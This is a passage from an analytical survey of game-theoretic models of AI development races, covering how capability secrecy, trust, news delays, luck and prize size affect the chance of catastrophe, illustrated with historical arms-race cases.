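Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, because a close rival becomes more likely. With *e* = 1 and *µ* = 10, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 9.7% to 22% when capabilities are public knowledge. But when each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 1.3% to 0.5%, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

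### Adding luck to the race

In this model the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, published online in 2023 and in a journal issue in 2024, add it to a race between two states for a powerful military technology. They keep the other main assumptions but replace the rule for winning with a *logistic contest function*. If the states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

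exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)].

The number *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. At *m* = 0, a coin toss decides the winner, whatever the scores. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 2, 65% when it is 6 and 88% when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the race becomes the one Armstrong and colleagues studied.

Decisiveness determines how much a state gains by cutting safety. If two states know they are equally capable, a small cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning by *m*/4 times the size of the cut. (Emery-Xu and colleagues call this the effect of a change in decisiveness, but it is the effect of a change in the score.) A state that balances this gain against the added risk, as before, chooses a safety level of 2/(*me*), or full safety if *m* is at most 2/*e*.

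When the states are unequal one has to solve for both safety levels at once. The table does so for *e* = 0.9.

| Decisiveness | Risk when the states are equal | Risk when one leads by 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44% | 21% |
| 10 | 78% | 35% |
| No luck at all | 100% | 20% |

Revealing capabilities therefore makes states compete less if they discover they are far apart, but makes them abandon much of their safety to get ahead if they discover they are close. Luck weakens the effect on close rivals, because each reduction in safety gains them less. In the column for unequal states, the risk is highest at *m* = 10 partly because the weaker state, which takes much greater risks, still wins about one race in seven.

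Emery-Xu and colleagues simulate the race for *µ* = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9. The risk is higher when both states' capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own if decisiveness is above about 6, and lower if it is below that. They also prove that, as in the model without luck, the race is always at least as safe when neither state knows either capability as when each knows only its own.

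The switch at 6 is specific to those two values. With *µ* = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, the formulas for a race without luck give a risk of about 49.5% in both cases, as a label on the corresponding graph in the August 2023 preprint also indicates. Public knowledge is therefore worse only above a decisiveness of 6, and its disadvantage disappears as decisiveness grows without limit. With *µ* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.5, public knowledge is safer even when there is no luck.

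For a race without luck, Emery-Xu and colleagues also state when public knowledge is the more dangerous. Both the preprint and the journal version print the condition as *µ* > [(*e* + 1)³ + *e*²]/(3*e*). But comparing the two risks in the last column of the earlier table gives a square in place of the cube:

*µ* > [(*e* + 1)² + *e*²]/(3*e*).

The printed condition for public knowledge to be more dangerous than private knowledge is too strict. At an enmity of 1 it requires *µ* to be above 3, but at *µ* = 2 the risk is already 42% with public knowledge and 33% with private knowledge. The corrected condition is exact for enmities up to about 0.62. Above that, public knowledge becomes more dangerous at a lower *µ* than the corrected formula gives. The actual thresholds are 1.44 for an enmity of 0.9 and 1 for an enmity of 1. The error does not affect the broader finding that either kind of knowledge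 can be the more dangerous one.

So far, the risk has depended only on the winner's safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let it depend on the loser's safety, as it would if both states tested dangerous systems during the race. The risk then rises under all three assumptions about what the states know, because a state's caution slows only that state, while part of the benefit goes to its rival. With *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 and no luck, shared ignorance led to no risk when only the winner's safety counted. If both states' safety counts equally, each halves its safety and the risk becomes 50%.

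A close race can be less dangerous than an uneven one, even when everyone's capability is known. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), states see each other's technical knowledge grow over time and decide whether to deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. If enmity is moderate or the weaker state is far behind, the weaker state waits unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous, as in the other two models. But if enmity is high and the weaker state is fairly capable, it risks deploying a technology it does not fully understand. Catching up then reduces the danger because the model lets states wait, and a state that has caught up can hope to win later with a safer version.

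### Missiles, Sputnik and South Africa

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four historical cases, one for each combination of a large or small gap and secret or public capabilities.

Their example of a large gap and secret capabilities is the American and Soviet race to build intercontinental missiles. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds by 1959. The United States built missiles quickly because it believed it was behind. In 1961, when it had 40, it learned that the Soviet Union had only four.

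This example shows that a country can race because it wrongly thinks it is losing, but it does not fit the model well. The United States had over 1,000 missiles by 1965 and built more than 95% of them after learning that it was not behind, so fear of being behind cannot explain most of the build-up. States in the model may also be unlucky in the rival they draw, but they always know the correct odds, whereas the US Air Force's estimates were badly wrong. Finally, the missile figures count copies of a weapon that both sides already had, while the model describes a race to develop something new. Emery-Xu and colleagues draw this distinction themselves.

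They also suggest that the build-up might not have happened if the Soviet leaders had backed up their claims. They could not, because the claims were false. An honest and believable disclosure might have helped, but it would have revealed the weakness Khrushchev was trying to hide.

The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 is the example of a small gap that became public. The United States had known about the Soviet satellite programme but underestimated it, and President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority for the American programme. He did so after the launch, and an American satellite reached orbit in January 1958. The timing fits the prediction that a close and visible rival makes a state hurry. There is less evidence that hurrying created danger, and Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge in a note that the space race probably carried less risk than many other technology races.

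South Africa's nuclear programme is the example of a small gap with secret capabilities. South Africa began the programme in 1971, assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990, without setting off a race. But it is hard to say whom it was racing against. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention its enmity with the two superpowers, but both had possessed nuclear weapons for decades, so the gap was not small and South Africa could not have beaten them to the weapon. Secrecy may well have kept other countries from responding, but their situation differed from that of two developers close to the same breakthrough.

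The fourth case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries such as Argentina and Brazil refrained from competing with nuclear powers they could see were far ahead. The model predicts this when the gap in capability is large and public. But the treaty also offered these countries civilian technology, and a weapons programme would have risked retaliation, so the size of the gap may not have been the deciding factor.

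Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as their example of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so it was unclear what extra effort would achieve, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take, and it spent heavily. It later went ahead with the first test although some of its physicists were still uneasy that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This is the most persuasive of the examples, because it follows one project as the uncertainty shrank. But as they note, the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose, so the race cannot explain all of those risks.

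The historical cases cannot test the model, because there is only one for each combination and each was chosen to illustrate it. The point about belief carries over most readily to AI. States act on how decisive they think a race is, so Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that exaggerated claims of rapid, certain progress could make the race more dangerous. They leave for later work the case in which a state does not know how decisive its rival thinks the race is. In that case, a state might cut corners on safety because it suspects its rival believes the exaggerations, even if it does not believe them itself.

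### Doubt about who would win

Even if both sides know exactly how capable the other is, neither may know who will win the race, because luck also affects the outcome. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) studies how this uncertainty affects the prospects for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at virtually all economically relevant work. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for such a prohibition.

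Each of two states chooses either to pause, which makes it fully safe, or to race, which carries a 15% risk of disaster if it wins. Roussel and colleagues use the same contest function as Emery-Xu and colleagues, but with *σ*, which equals 1/*m*, so a higher *σ* means that luck matters more. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If there is a disaster, both states lose *C*.

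For two equally capable states and a winner's advantage of 1, their formulas give these thresholds.

| *σ* | Pausing is best if the rival pauses | Pausing is best whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | *C* of at least 1.59 | *C* of at least 8.86 |
| 0.2 | *C* of at least 0.76 | *C* of at least 2.16 |

Below the first threshold, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, and between the two thresholds they are in an assurance game. Luck lowers both thresholds because it makes cheating less useful. A state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time when *σ* is 0.1, but only 68% when *σ* is 0.2. A smaller winner's advantage has a similar effect. If *W* is 0.7 and *σ* is 0.1, the first threshold falls from 1.59 to 0.81.

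In Roussel and colleagues' model, a disaster can cost more than a safe win is worth. They present this as a departure from Armstrong and colleagues, but the difference is mostly one of scale. On Armstrong and colleagues' scale, where a disaster is worth 0 and a safe win 1, the model's enmity is *W*/(1 + *C*), so raising the cost of disaster has the same effect as lowering enmity. A cost of 1.59 corresponds to an enmity of about 0.39. The assurance game appears because states must choose between full safety and a fixed 15% risk, and cannot reduce safety gradually.

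The thresholds are sensitive to that 15%, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. If racing carried a 5% risk, *C* would have to be at least 2.9 for a joint pause to hold when *σ* is 0.1. "Pause" is also misleading, since one of the states in the model still builds superintelligence and wins. The result is better evidence that states might agree to develop superintelligence safely than that they would agree not to develop it.

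In Roussel and colleagues' model, *σ* measures only how much luck decides the winner. They describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the model someone always wins. Both states know *σ* and the gap between them, so neither has private information. Roussel and colleagues leave uncertainty about the gap to future work, but they conjecture that it would make a moratorium easier to sustain, citing Armstrong and colleagues. That earlier model supports the conjecture only in part. In it, the race is safer when neither side knows either side's capability, but when each knows only its own, the danger can be greater than if both capabilities were known to both sides.

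### Capability and safety practices are different secrets

These results all concern hidden or uncertain capability, and no developer in these models is unsure of its rival's attitude to safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, all teams know that they have the same enmity and regard a disaster as equally bad. No team sees a rival's safety level before choosing its own, but it can work out the rule its rival follows. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, every team chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*). Each team can work out that its rivals will choose this level, so the teams would learn nothing if their safety practices were published.

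If teams were unsure of each other's attitudes, the solution would no longer work as it stands. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety is ∆/*e*, where ∆ is its lead and *e* is the second team's enmity, because the leader only has to make overtaking unattractive to that team. With a lead of 0.4, the leader can be fully safe if its rival's enmity is 0.4, but only half as safe if it is 0.8. A leader that does not know which kind of rival it faces must either give up some safety, perhaps unnecessarily, or risk being overtaken. Better information about the rival's attitude could make the race safer in this case.

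Information about a binding safety choice can have an even larger effect. Suppose two teams know they are equally capable, so ∆ is zero, and no luck is involved. If they choose at the same time, both abandon safety altogether and disaster is certain. If one team instead fixes its safety level first, publicly and irreversibly, the other can win by being very slightly less safe and has no reason to cut any further. The first team will lose whatever it does, so it chooses full safety, because it gets 1 − *e* if its rival wins safely and nothing if there is a disaster. The risk falls from 100% to almost nothing, although the teams know no more about each other's capabilities than before.

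Luck weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. With a decisiveness of 10 and an enmity of 0.9, the risk of disaster falls from 78% to about 16%. The team that commits first wins only 14% of the time, but its average payoff rises from 0.12 to 0.21 because disasters are much rarer. But its rival's payoff rises to 0.72, so each team would rather wait for the other to commit.

The conclusion that "information is dangerous" does not carry over directly to the disclosure of safety practices, because the harm in these models comes from close rivals learning that they are close. A company that publishes how it tests its models, or how much it spends on safety, does not necessarily reveal this, but it might do so indirectly. When each team knows only its own capability, stronger teams choose more safety, so a rival could infer a team's capability from its safety level. At an enmity of 1, a team that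 disclosed a safety level of 0.4 before the race would reveal a capability of 0.8. The inference would be weaker in practice, because real safety spending depends on much else besides capability. A disclosure rule could try to limit it further by covering procedures but not test results.

The case for hiding capabilities also does not carry over directly to a longer race, in which developers can respond to one another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a model in which developers see a rival's progress only after a delay. According to that summary, hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain *pacing*, or advancing no faster than safety work does. The benefit of a visible safety choice depends on the first team being unable to reverse it, as it did in the arms-race model when firms chose in turn.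 A published promise meets that condition only if the rival can verify that the team is keeping it.

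## Not knowing whether a rival will ever stop

The race models in the previous section end once each team has chosen a level of safety. A firm considering a halt to development must also think about what its rival will do next, because halting removes the danger only if the rival halts too. The firm may not know how soon the rival will notice, or whether it would follow at all. *Racing to Ruin*, a July 2026 working paper by Fudenberg and Koh, starts with a race without these uncertainties and adds them one at a time.

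In the model, two firms advance the same technology at the same steady speed, and each decides only when to stop. Stopping is final. A firm's profit at any moment rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While at least one firm is still advancing, a disaster can strike and end both firms' profits for good. Its probability per unit of time, the *hazard rate*, depends on the leading firm's level of technology, as if the disaster lay at some unknown level that only the leader can reach. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built. Firms cannot spend on safety, so stopping is their only precaution.

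### How far the firms go when nothing is hidden

Suppose each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and both know that both are rational. A firm deciding whether to go a little further weighs the proportional growth in its profit against the hazard rate. If a small step raises all its future profit by 3% and carries a 2% risk of losing everything, the step is worth taking.

Fudenberg and Koh derive an upper bound on how far the race can go by imagining a firm that is level with its rival and always believes the rival is about to stop. The firm expects to pull ahead, so it overestimates the profit from advancing. When the rival keeps up, the firm forms the same belief again. It stops only when the danger outweighs even this overestimated profit. Rational firms never race past that point. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too, because a firm left racing alone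 would choose to stop, and it cannot do better by going on.

The lower bound is the point at which a monopolist, a firm whose rival has made no progress, would stop. The model assumes that a rival's progress never reduces the proportional value of a firm's own progress. A monopolist therefore has the weakest reason to continue, and no equilibrium ends before that point. Within these bounds, the firms either stop together at the upper bound or stop at different times before it. They cannot stop together earlier because each would prefer to continue a little longer than the other.

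One of the paper's examples shows how much room this leaves. A firm's profit is its market share times a prize that grows at a rate of 0.3 as its technology advances. Its market share depends on its lead, using the same logistic formula that Emery-Xu and colleagues used for the chance of winning. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. The table also gives the point at which the firms would do best to stop together, and the chance that disaster strikes first.

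| Stopping point | Technology level | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Best for both firms together | 1.0 | 22% |
| Monopolist (lower bound) | 1.9 | 44% |
| Firm that keeps expecting its rival to stop (upper bound) | 3.5 | 78% |

With these values, in one equilibrium both firms go to the upper bound. Even with full information and complete trust in each other, they accept a 78% chance of disaster, although both would gain by stopping at 1.0. The bounds are closer in an example where better technology lowers production costs, at 0.51 and 0.59.

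### When news of a stop travels slowly

In the next version, a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. Until the news arrives, the firm cannot tell whether its rival is still racing, and even afterward it does not know when the rival stopped. News arrives at rate *ω*, so the average delay is 1/*ω*, and a higher *ω* means more transparency.

A firm that stops first now stands still while its rival's technology improves, and it still risks disaster because the rival is still advancing. To isolate these risks, Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that have already reached the upper bound, so each would stop immediately if it knew the other had stopped. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate *β*. The hazard rate *λ* is constant and greater than *α*, and the firms discount future profit at rate *r*.

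The values below are multiples of the firm's current profit, for *α* = 0.5, *β* = 0.25, *λ* = 1, *r* = 0.3 and *ω* = 0.5. Because *λ* is 1, one unit of time is the average wait for a disaster if the race continues.

| What happens | Formula | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop now | 1/*r* | 3.33 |
| Rival has stopped, and the firm races until it learns this | (*r* + *ω*) / [*r*(*ω* + *r* + *λ* − *α*)] | 2.05 |
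| Firm stops first, and the rival stops when it learns this | see below | 1.30 |
| Both race until disaster | 1/(*r* + *λ* − *α* + *β*) | 0.95 |
| Firm stops, and the rival never does | 1/(*r* + *λ* + *β*) | 0.65 |

The value of stopping first lies between the value of stopping alone (0.65) and the value of a joint stop (3.33). It equals 0.65 plus a fraction *ω*/(*ω* + *r* + *λ* + *β*) of the difference. This fraction is larger when news arrives faster.

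If stopping first is worth less than 0.95, both firms racing until disaster is an equilibrium, even though each knows that the other is rational. This happens when *ω* is below

*rα* / (*λ* − *α* + *β*),

which is 0.2 here, an average delay of five units. The firms can therefore tolerate very slow news. At that delay, the rival learns of the stop before disaster strikes only about one time in six, but a safe future is worth so much more than the race that one chance in six is enough. Slow news also does not force the firms to race, since stopping together immediately remains an equilibrium.

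Once *ω* exceeds 0.2, the race ends in every equilibrium unless disaster comes first. The firms may still delay, because each would rather stop second. Economists call such a contest a *war of attrition*. Every moment of delay harms both firms, and the advantage of stopping second lasts only until the news gets through, so faster news reduces the gain from holding out.

Fudenberg and Koh also prove, for a wider class of races, that the firms overshoot the upper bound by an amount that shrinks in proportion to the average delay. This guarantee is conservative. With the numbers above, it applies only once *ω* reaches about 21, a hundred times the value at which the firms actually start to stop.

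### A rival that never stops

So far, each firm has been unsure only about what the other has done. The next step is to make each unsure about what kind of firm the other is, using an idea from *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982). That paper re-examines a game by the economist Reinhard Selten in which a chain store faces possible competitors in one market after another, and must either fight each newcomer at a loss or share the market. If everyone knows the store is rational, it never fights. Fighting in the last market would deter nobody, so the store would share it. Competitors know this, so fighting in the market before that would deter nobody either, and so on back to the first.

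Kreps and Wilson added a small probability that the store prefers fighting. Even this small probability gives an ordinary store a reason to fight early on, because fighting makes it look like the kind that prefers it and keeps competitors away until near the end.

The unusual type in the race is a firm that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh call it "crazy", but a firm could have ordinary reasons to behave this way, such as thinking a disaster is very unlikely. Each firm is rational with probability *p*, independently of the other, and Fudenberg and Koh use "trust" to mean *p*. The odds *ℓ* = *p*/(1 − *p*) are convenient to work with, and equal 1 at a trust of 50% and 3 at 75%.

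A reputation for toughness helps the chain store because its competitors back down. In the race, it would hurt a firm, because a rival that is certain the firm will never stop gets 0.95 from racing and 0.65 from stopping, so it races too. A rational firm would rather prove that it is rational, which it can do only by stopping. But the rival doesn't see that proof immediately, and the firm cannot take it back if the rival turns out to be the type that never stops.

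### Three zones of trust

Rational firms can end the race in two ways, and each requires a different amount of trust.

They can stop together at a date that both expect. A firm that stops on that date gets 3.33 if its rival is rational and 0.65 if it is not. It could instead race on and stop only when it hears that the rival has stopped, which gives it 2.05 or 0.95. Stopping is at least as good if the odds that the rival is rational are at least

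*A* = (0.95 − 0.65) / (3.33 − 2.05) ≈ 0.24,

or a trust of 19%.

Alternatively, one firm can stop first and hope that the other follows. It then gets 1.30 if the rival is rational and 0.65 if not, compared with 0.95 if both race on. This is worthwhile if the odds are at least

*B* = (0.95 − 0.65) / (1.30 − 0.95) ≈ 0.88,

or a trust of 47%. The two cutoffs divide trust into three zones.

| Zone | Odds that the rival is rational | Trust in the example | Equilibria |
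|---|---|---|---|
| Low | *ℓ* < *A* | Below 19% | No firm ever stops, and disaster is certain |
| Medium | *A* ≤ *ℓ* ≤ *B* | 19% to 47% | Rational firms may all stop at once, or no firm may ever stop |
| High | *ℓ* > *B* | Above 47% | Two rational firms race forever with probability at most (*B*/*ℓ*)², and may stop at once |

In the medium zone, neither firm will stop first, but both will stop on an agreed date if each expects the other to. A joint announcement could therefore affect whether they stop, even if it were not binding, although Fudenberg and Koh do not model announcements.

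These zones apply when *A* is below *B* and *ω* is at least *β*. If news is slower (*ω* < *β*), *A* stays at its value for *ω* = *β*. If *A* is above *B*, there is no medium zone, and *B* separates low trust from high.

The square in the high zone arises because both firms must hold out for the race to last forever. Suppose that with probability *s* a rational firm never stops first. After a long time in which neither firm stops, its rival puts the odds that it is facing such a firm, rather than one that would never stop even if the rival did, at about *ℓs*. A rational firm would follow if the rival stopped, so if *ℓs* is above *B*, the rival does better to stop first, and the race ends. The race can therefore last forever only if *s* is at most *B*/*ℓ* for each firm, and the chance that both hold out is then at most (*B*/*ℓ*)².

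| Trust | Chance that two rational firms race forever | Chance that at least one firm is the type that never stops |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | At most 78% | 75% |
| 75% | At most 9% | 44% |
| 90% | At most 1% | 19% |
| 99% | Less than 0.01% | 2% |

The last column is easy to overlook because the result about squares covers only pairs of rational firms. Greater trust soon removes the danger that two such firms destroy each other through mutual suspicion, but it does not reduce the danger from a rival that really will not stop. In this model, one such rival makes disaster certain. At a trust of 90%, nearly all the remaining danger comes from such rivals. The table assumes that trust is accurate. If firms believed that 90% of rivals were rational when only half were, they would stop readily and still face a 75% chance of disaster.

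### How much trust the firms need

In the low zone, a firm has to think it more than 81% likely that its rival will never stop. In the one-off arms-race game, by contrast, a 10% share of reckless firms was enough to make everyone cut corners. The rational firms in this race are all alike, so fear of reckless firms cannot lead one type of rational firm after another to cut corners, as it did in the arms-race game.

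But the cutoffs vary a great deal with the hazard rate, as the next table shows. Everything else is the same as before.

| Hazard rate *λ* | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 64% | 90% |
| 1 | 19% | 47% |
| 2 | 4% | 20% |

Firms need the most trust in each other when the danger only slightly exceeds what they gain by carrying on. As the danger grows, the race becomes worth less, so they have less to lose by stopping alone. A technology that everyone agrees is extremely dangerous may therefore be easier to halt than one that is moderately dangerous.

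Fudenberg and Koh's proof that low trust makes disaster certain assumes a constant hazard rate. Both cutoffs fall towards zero as the hazard rate rises, so if the danger kept growing as the technology advanced, even a distrustful firm would probably stop eventually, though perhaps only after most of the risk had been taken.

More patient firms need less trust because they put more weight on the safe profits that follow a joint stop. The paper's graphs use a discount rate of 0.1 instead of 0.3, which lowers the cutoffs from 19% and 47% to 9% and 17%. But 0.1 violates the paper's condition that *r* must be greater than *α* − *β*, so 0.3 is the safer rate for an illustration.

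### Whether transparency can replace trust

Neither trust nor transparency can fully make up for a lack of the other. If news takes more than five units of time on average, racing until disaster remains an equilibrium even when each firm is certain that the other is rational. Faster news lowers the level of trust a firm needs in order to stop first, but never below 11% in this example. Below that level, every equilibrium ends in disaster, however fast the news is.

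Between these limits, more transparency can worsen the outcome before further increases improve it. Faster news encourages a firm to stop first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. It also reduces the loss from waiting for proof that the rival has stopped, which undermines any plan to stop together. The table shows the result when trust is 20%.

| Average delay of news | What can happen at a trust of 20% |
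|---|---|
| More than 1.8 | Rational firms stop together, or no firm ever stops |
| Between 0.48 and 1.8 | No firm ever stops |
| Less than 0.48 | A firm may stop first, and rational firms are no longer certain to race forever |

The same reversal occurs at any trust between about 16% and 27%. Above 27%, faster news never makes racing the only possible outcome. Even at 20%, the reversal involves long delays. If a continuing race would lead to disaster after ten years on average, and the other rates are scaled to match, the harmful delays range from about five to 18 years. A rival would probably notice a complete halt sooner than that, if only because no new models appeared. If disaster were only two years away, the range would be about one to three and a half years, and the problem would be more realistic.

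The calculation also treats stopping as a single event that a rival either has or has not heard about. In their later model, Fudenberg and Koh let firms change speed, so firms have more to hide than whether they have stopped.

### A race in which the rival is sure to go on

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies a race without this kind of doubt. Two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can. Whoever deploys first pays a cost *I*. With probability *q* the system is safe and the first player wins a prize *V*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe, which costs each player *D*. In the simplest case the loser gets no share of the prize, so the payoffs are:

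- for the first to deploy, *qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*
- for the other player, −(1 − *q*)*D*

Suppose *q* = 0.8, *I* = 10, *D* = 100 and *V* = 25. The first to deploy then gets −10 on average and the other gets −20, so each player would rather be first, even at an expected loss. The expected harm from the catastrophe, 20, lowers both payoffs equally, so it doesn't affect which is higher. Players deploy as soon as *V* exceeds *I*/*q*, or 12.5, however bad the catastrophe would be.

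Judged on its own, deployment is worthwhile only when *V* exceeds 37.5. Tan calls the range from 12.5 to 37.5, where players deploy at a loss, the "suicide region". If *D* rises to 1,000, the top of this range rises to 262.5 while the bottom stays at 12.5. A worse catastrophe therefore does not make players deploy any sooner, but it greatly widens the range in which they deploy at a loss.

This result depends on the model comparing first place with second. Someone always deploys, so a player gains nothing by holding back. Tan acknowledges this, and treats the rival's acceleration as the default once a race is under way. He contrasts his model with one that Abraham, Kavner and Moon published at the RAND Corporation in 2025. In their model, the players choose before the race begins, and mutual restraint can be stable if the potential disaster is severe enough.

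Suppose instead that the rival might also hold back, and that both players get 0 if neither deploys. Inside the suicide region, each player would then prefer mutual restraint, at 0, to deploying first, at −10. This is an assurance game. Tan's players deploy because they are certain that the rival will, which means that, in Fudenberg and Koh's terms, they have zero trust.

If a player thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back earns −20(1 − *p*) and deploying earns −10, so it should hold back if *p* is at least 1/2. More generally, the trust it needs is

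(*qV* − *I*) / [(1 − *q*)*D*],

the expected gain from winning divided by the expected cost of a catastrophe. The size of the catastrophe now matters a great deal. If *D* rises from 100 to 1,000, the trust needed falls from 50% to 5%.

The same change affects Tan's prediction about "warning shots", limited disasters that reveal how bad a larger one could be. Tan expects them to do little to slow the race unless they lead governments to change the payoffs, because a higher *D* cancels out. That holds if each player is sure the other will deploy. If there is even modest trust between them, a frightening accident could by itself make restraint the better choice.

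Beliefs about rivals enter Tan's model only through how safe a player thinks its rival's system would be. If a player thinks its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 but its rival's with only 0.7, letting the rival go first adds a tenth of *D* to the player's expected loss. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". In the example, the premium is 10, which cancels the cost of deployment and lowers the threshold from 12.5 to zero. In this case, a worse catastrophe does make the players hurry. Two players can each believe their own system is safer than the other's, though at most one can be right. A firm could be sure that its rival means well and still rush because it doubts the rival's competence.

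### How much of the danger comes from the prize

The upper bound in *Racing to Ruin* separates the effects of the prize from those of doubt. Until the firms reach it, they continue even if they trust each other completely and get news about each other immediately. In the market-share example, continuing to that bound leads to a 78% chance of disaster. If the firms split the market equally regardless of who was ahead, both bounds would fall to 1.0 and the chance of disaster to 22%. The difference comes from competition for market share, and better information about the rival would not remove it.

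Beyond the upper bound, however, two firms that trusted each other and could see each other would stop immediately, so any further danger comes from doubt or from a rival that really will never stop. The prize still affects how much trust the firms need. If *α*, the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the trust needed to stop together would fall from 19% to 9%, and the trust needed to stop first would fall from 47% to 24%.

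Measures that shrink the prize can therefore help in both parts of the race. Tan proposes guaranteeing the loser a share, as a windfall clause might. In the example with a catastrophe cost of 100, a 40% share raises the value at which players deploy from 12.5 to 62.5, which is best for the two players jointly. Making the first to deploy liable for an unsafe system could have the same effect, but the liability would have to be twice *D*. Tan acknowledges that nobody could put up that much money against a global catastrophe, but suggests smaller sums would still help.

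These results assume that stopping ends the danger, but someone could still steal or misuse a system that a firm had already built. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider a variant in which the hazard rate stays at its highest level after both firms stop. Because a firm can no longer escape the existing risk by stopping, it weighs further profit only against the *increase* in risk. It stops when its own progress raises its profit at a rate no higher than *λ*′/(*r* + *λ*), where *λ*′ is the rate at which the hazard rate *λ* is rising. A higher level of risk then prolongs the race, because firms already in great danger have less left to lose.

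In the market-share example, a firm that is level with its rival can raise its profit at a rate of 0.8 by advancing if the rival stands still. With the paper's discount rate of 0.1, *λ*′/(*r* + *λ*) never reaches 0.4, so the upper bound disappears. Both firms would still do best by stopping together at 1.0, but neither would have a reason to stop while they were level, even with complete trust and immediate news.

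## Not seeing a rival's internal models

The firms in *Racing to Ruin* could stop, but they could not slow down or restart. Real developers can slow down and speed up again, and they can keep their newest models to themselves, so a rival may see only what a firm was capable of some months ago. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study a race with these features. They first solve it with each firm's progress visible to the other, and then hide that progress for a fixed time, so that neither firm can see the other's recent speed or current position. Each firm always knows the other's payoffs, and neither suspects the other of being a type that never stops.

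### A race against a moving safety threshold

Each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, and the frontier is the higher of the two capabilities. A safety threshold represents the state of safety research or of society's preparedness. It advances at a constant speed *g*, which is below 1 and which neither firm can influence.

There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can end both firms' profits, and the hazard rate depends on how far above the threshold the frontier is. *Racing* means advancing at full speed, and *pacing* means moving along the threshold at speed *g*, which carries no risk. A firm that pauses after passing the threshold stays exposed until the threshold catches up with the frontier.

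The rates *α*, *β* and *r* mean the same as in *Racing to Ruin*. Here *β* must be smaller than *α*, and *r* greater than *α* − *β*. If two firms start level on the threshold with a profit of 1 each, pacing forever is worth

*P* = 1/[*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)]

to each of them. If they race forever and the hazard rate above the threshold is a constant *λ*, each gets

*R* = 1/(*r* − *α* + *β* + *λ*).

When the hazard rises with distance, there is no single *λ* to put into the second formula. Fudenberg and Koh therefore define the *effective hazard* as the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the true, rising hazard does. It is a weighted average of the hazards the firms would face as they race, with little weight on dates that are far off or that the firms may not survive to reach.

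In one of the paper's examples, *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 1/2. The hazard starts at zero and reaches 3.2 after one unit of racing, but the effective hazard is only 0.9. If the firms were more patient, with *r* = 1.5, the effective hazard would be about 1.26.

### Three levels of danger

The effective hazard determines which equilibria exist. The middle column uses the values of *α*, *β* and *g* from the example.

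| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing the outcome when both firms race with the outcome when both pace. In the example, racing multiplies both firms' profits by 1.65 relative to pacing over one unit of time. This gain offsets a chance of disaster of up to 39%, the chance that a hazard of 0.5 produces over the same time. Below the cutoff, both firms prefer the race, and better information about each other would not change that. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if the firms also counted the losses a disaster causes to everyone else.

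The upper cutoff concerns a firm that is slightly ahead, on the threshold, with a rival that will race regardless. If the leader slows to the threshold's speed, it gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)*α* but keeps both firms safe until the rival catches up. Above the cutoff, this brief safety is worth more than the growth, so the leader slows down and universal racing is no longer an equilibrium.

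A firm loses less by slowing down if its rival slows too, so the cutoff is lower in that case. The two cutoffs differ by (1 − *g*)*β*, so the middle region exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other.

Faster safety research favours pacing. With a constant hazard of 0.45, the firms can only race at *g* = 0.5, can either race or pace at 0.6, and no longer have racing as an equilibrium at 0.8. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows with distance, faster safety research cannot rule out racing at every level of risk, even when *g* is close to 1, because the frontier then pulls away from the threshold so slowly that racing stays fairly safe for a long time.

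### Why expectations decide the middle case

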